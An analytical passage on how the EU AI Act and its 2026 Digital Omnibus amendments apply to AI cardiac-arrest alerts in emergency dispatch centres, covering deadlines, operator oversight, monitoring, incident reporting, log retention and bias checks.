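The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, including those for emergency calls.

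Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold later. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public emergency centre that installs an alert in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before most of these duties apply.

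It is unclear whether retraining a model on new calls would count as a significant change. If it does, a provider whose model performs poorly on an accent has a reason to delay retraining, because retraining would make the full duties apply sooner.

One training duty already applies, though an amendment has weakened it. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A centre could plausibly comply with a short course that includes no practice with false alerts.

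### What naming a supervisor would achieve

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it provides human oversight. A chart would not be enough in an emergency centre, because a supervisor who is not on the call cannot overrule an alert in the few seconds available. The operator therefore has to be one of the overseers, with the training and authority to overrule alerts. Operators do not have that authority in practice if they expect a reprimand for ignoring an alert.

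The table shows how far a centre could get by putting one supervisor in charge.

| Duty | What the supervisor could do | What the centre would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, trained overseers | Arrange courses and keep attendance records | Evidence that operators can tell true alerts from false ones |
| Power to override | Confirm in writing that operators may ignore alerts | A record of how operators responded to each alert |
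| Monitoring | Read reports and contact the provider | Patients' outcomes, including after ignored alerts |
| Logs | Make sure nobody deletes them too soon | Software that creates them |
| Serious incidents | Send the report | A way to discover that a patient came to harm |
| Informing staff and callers | Issue the notices | Little else |

Monitoring is the hardest duty to carry out well. To judge whether an operator was right to ignore an alert, the centre has to link the alert to the operator's actions and the patient's outcome. Ambulance crews can report the outcome only if an ambulance went. If the operator gave advice or sent the caller to a nurse line, the centre would need hospital or death records. The Copenhagen researchers were able to use a national cardiac arrest registry, but Seattle's fire department does not track the callers it transfers.

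The Act does not clearly require a centre to make this link. Centres have to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the provider largely determines what they monitor. If the instructions mention only outages and the number of alerts, a centre could comply without learning how often its operators were right.

Reporting serious incidents also depends on the missing data about which calls were confirmed cardiac arrests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which includes any incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. During the Copenhagen trial, the model missed 15% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, or about ten a month. Many of those patients would have died anyway, and a model that misses 15% of arrests may be working as its provider described.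 Counting every miss as an incident would make reports routine, while counting only an unusual number of misses would require the centre to know its usual number. Either way, the centre would have to match its calls with confirmed arrests.

Six months of logs would also give a centre little to learn from. In the Copenhagen trial, operators missed 54 flagged arrests, or about 20 every six months. That might be enough to notice that something was wrong, but not to tell whether the problem was a particular shift, accent or type of call. Six months is only the minimum, so a centre that wants to learn from ignored alerts should keep the relevant logs for longer if data protection law allows.

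The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers, so a dispatch centre could use such data to check whether alerts miss more cardiac arrests among some groups of callers than others. The centre would still need enough confirmed arrests in each group, which could take years for a small group.
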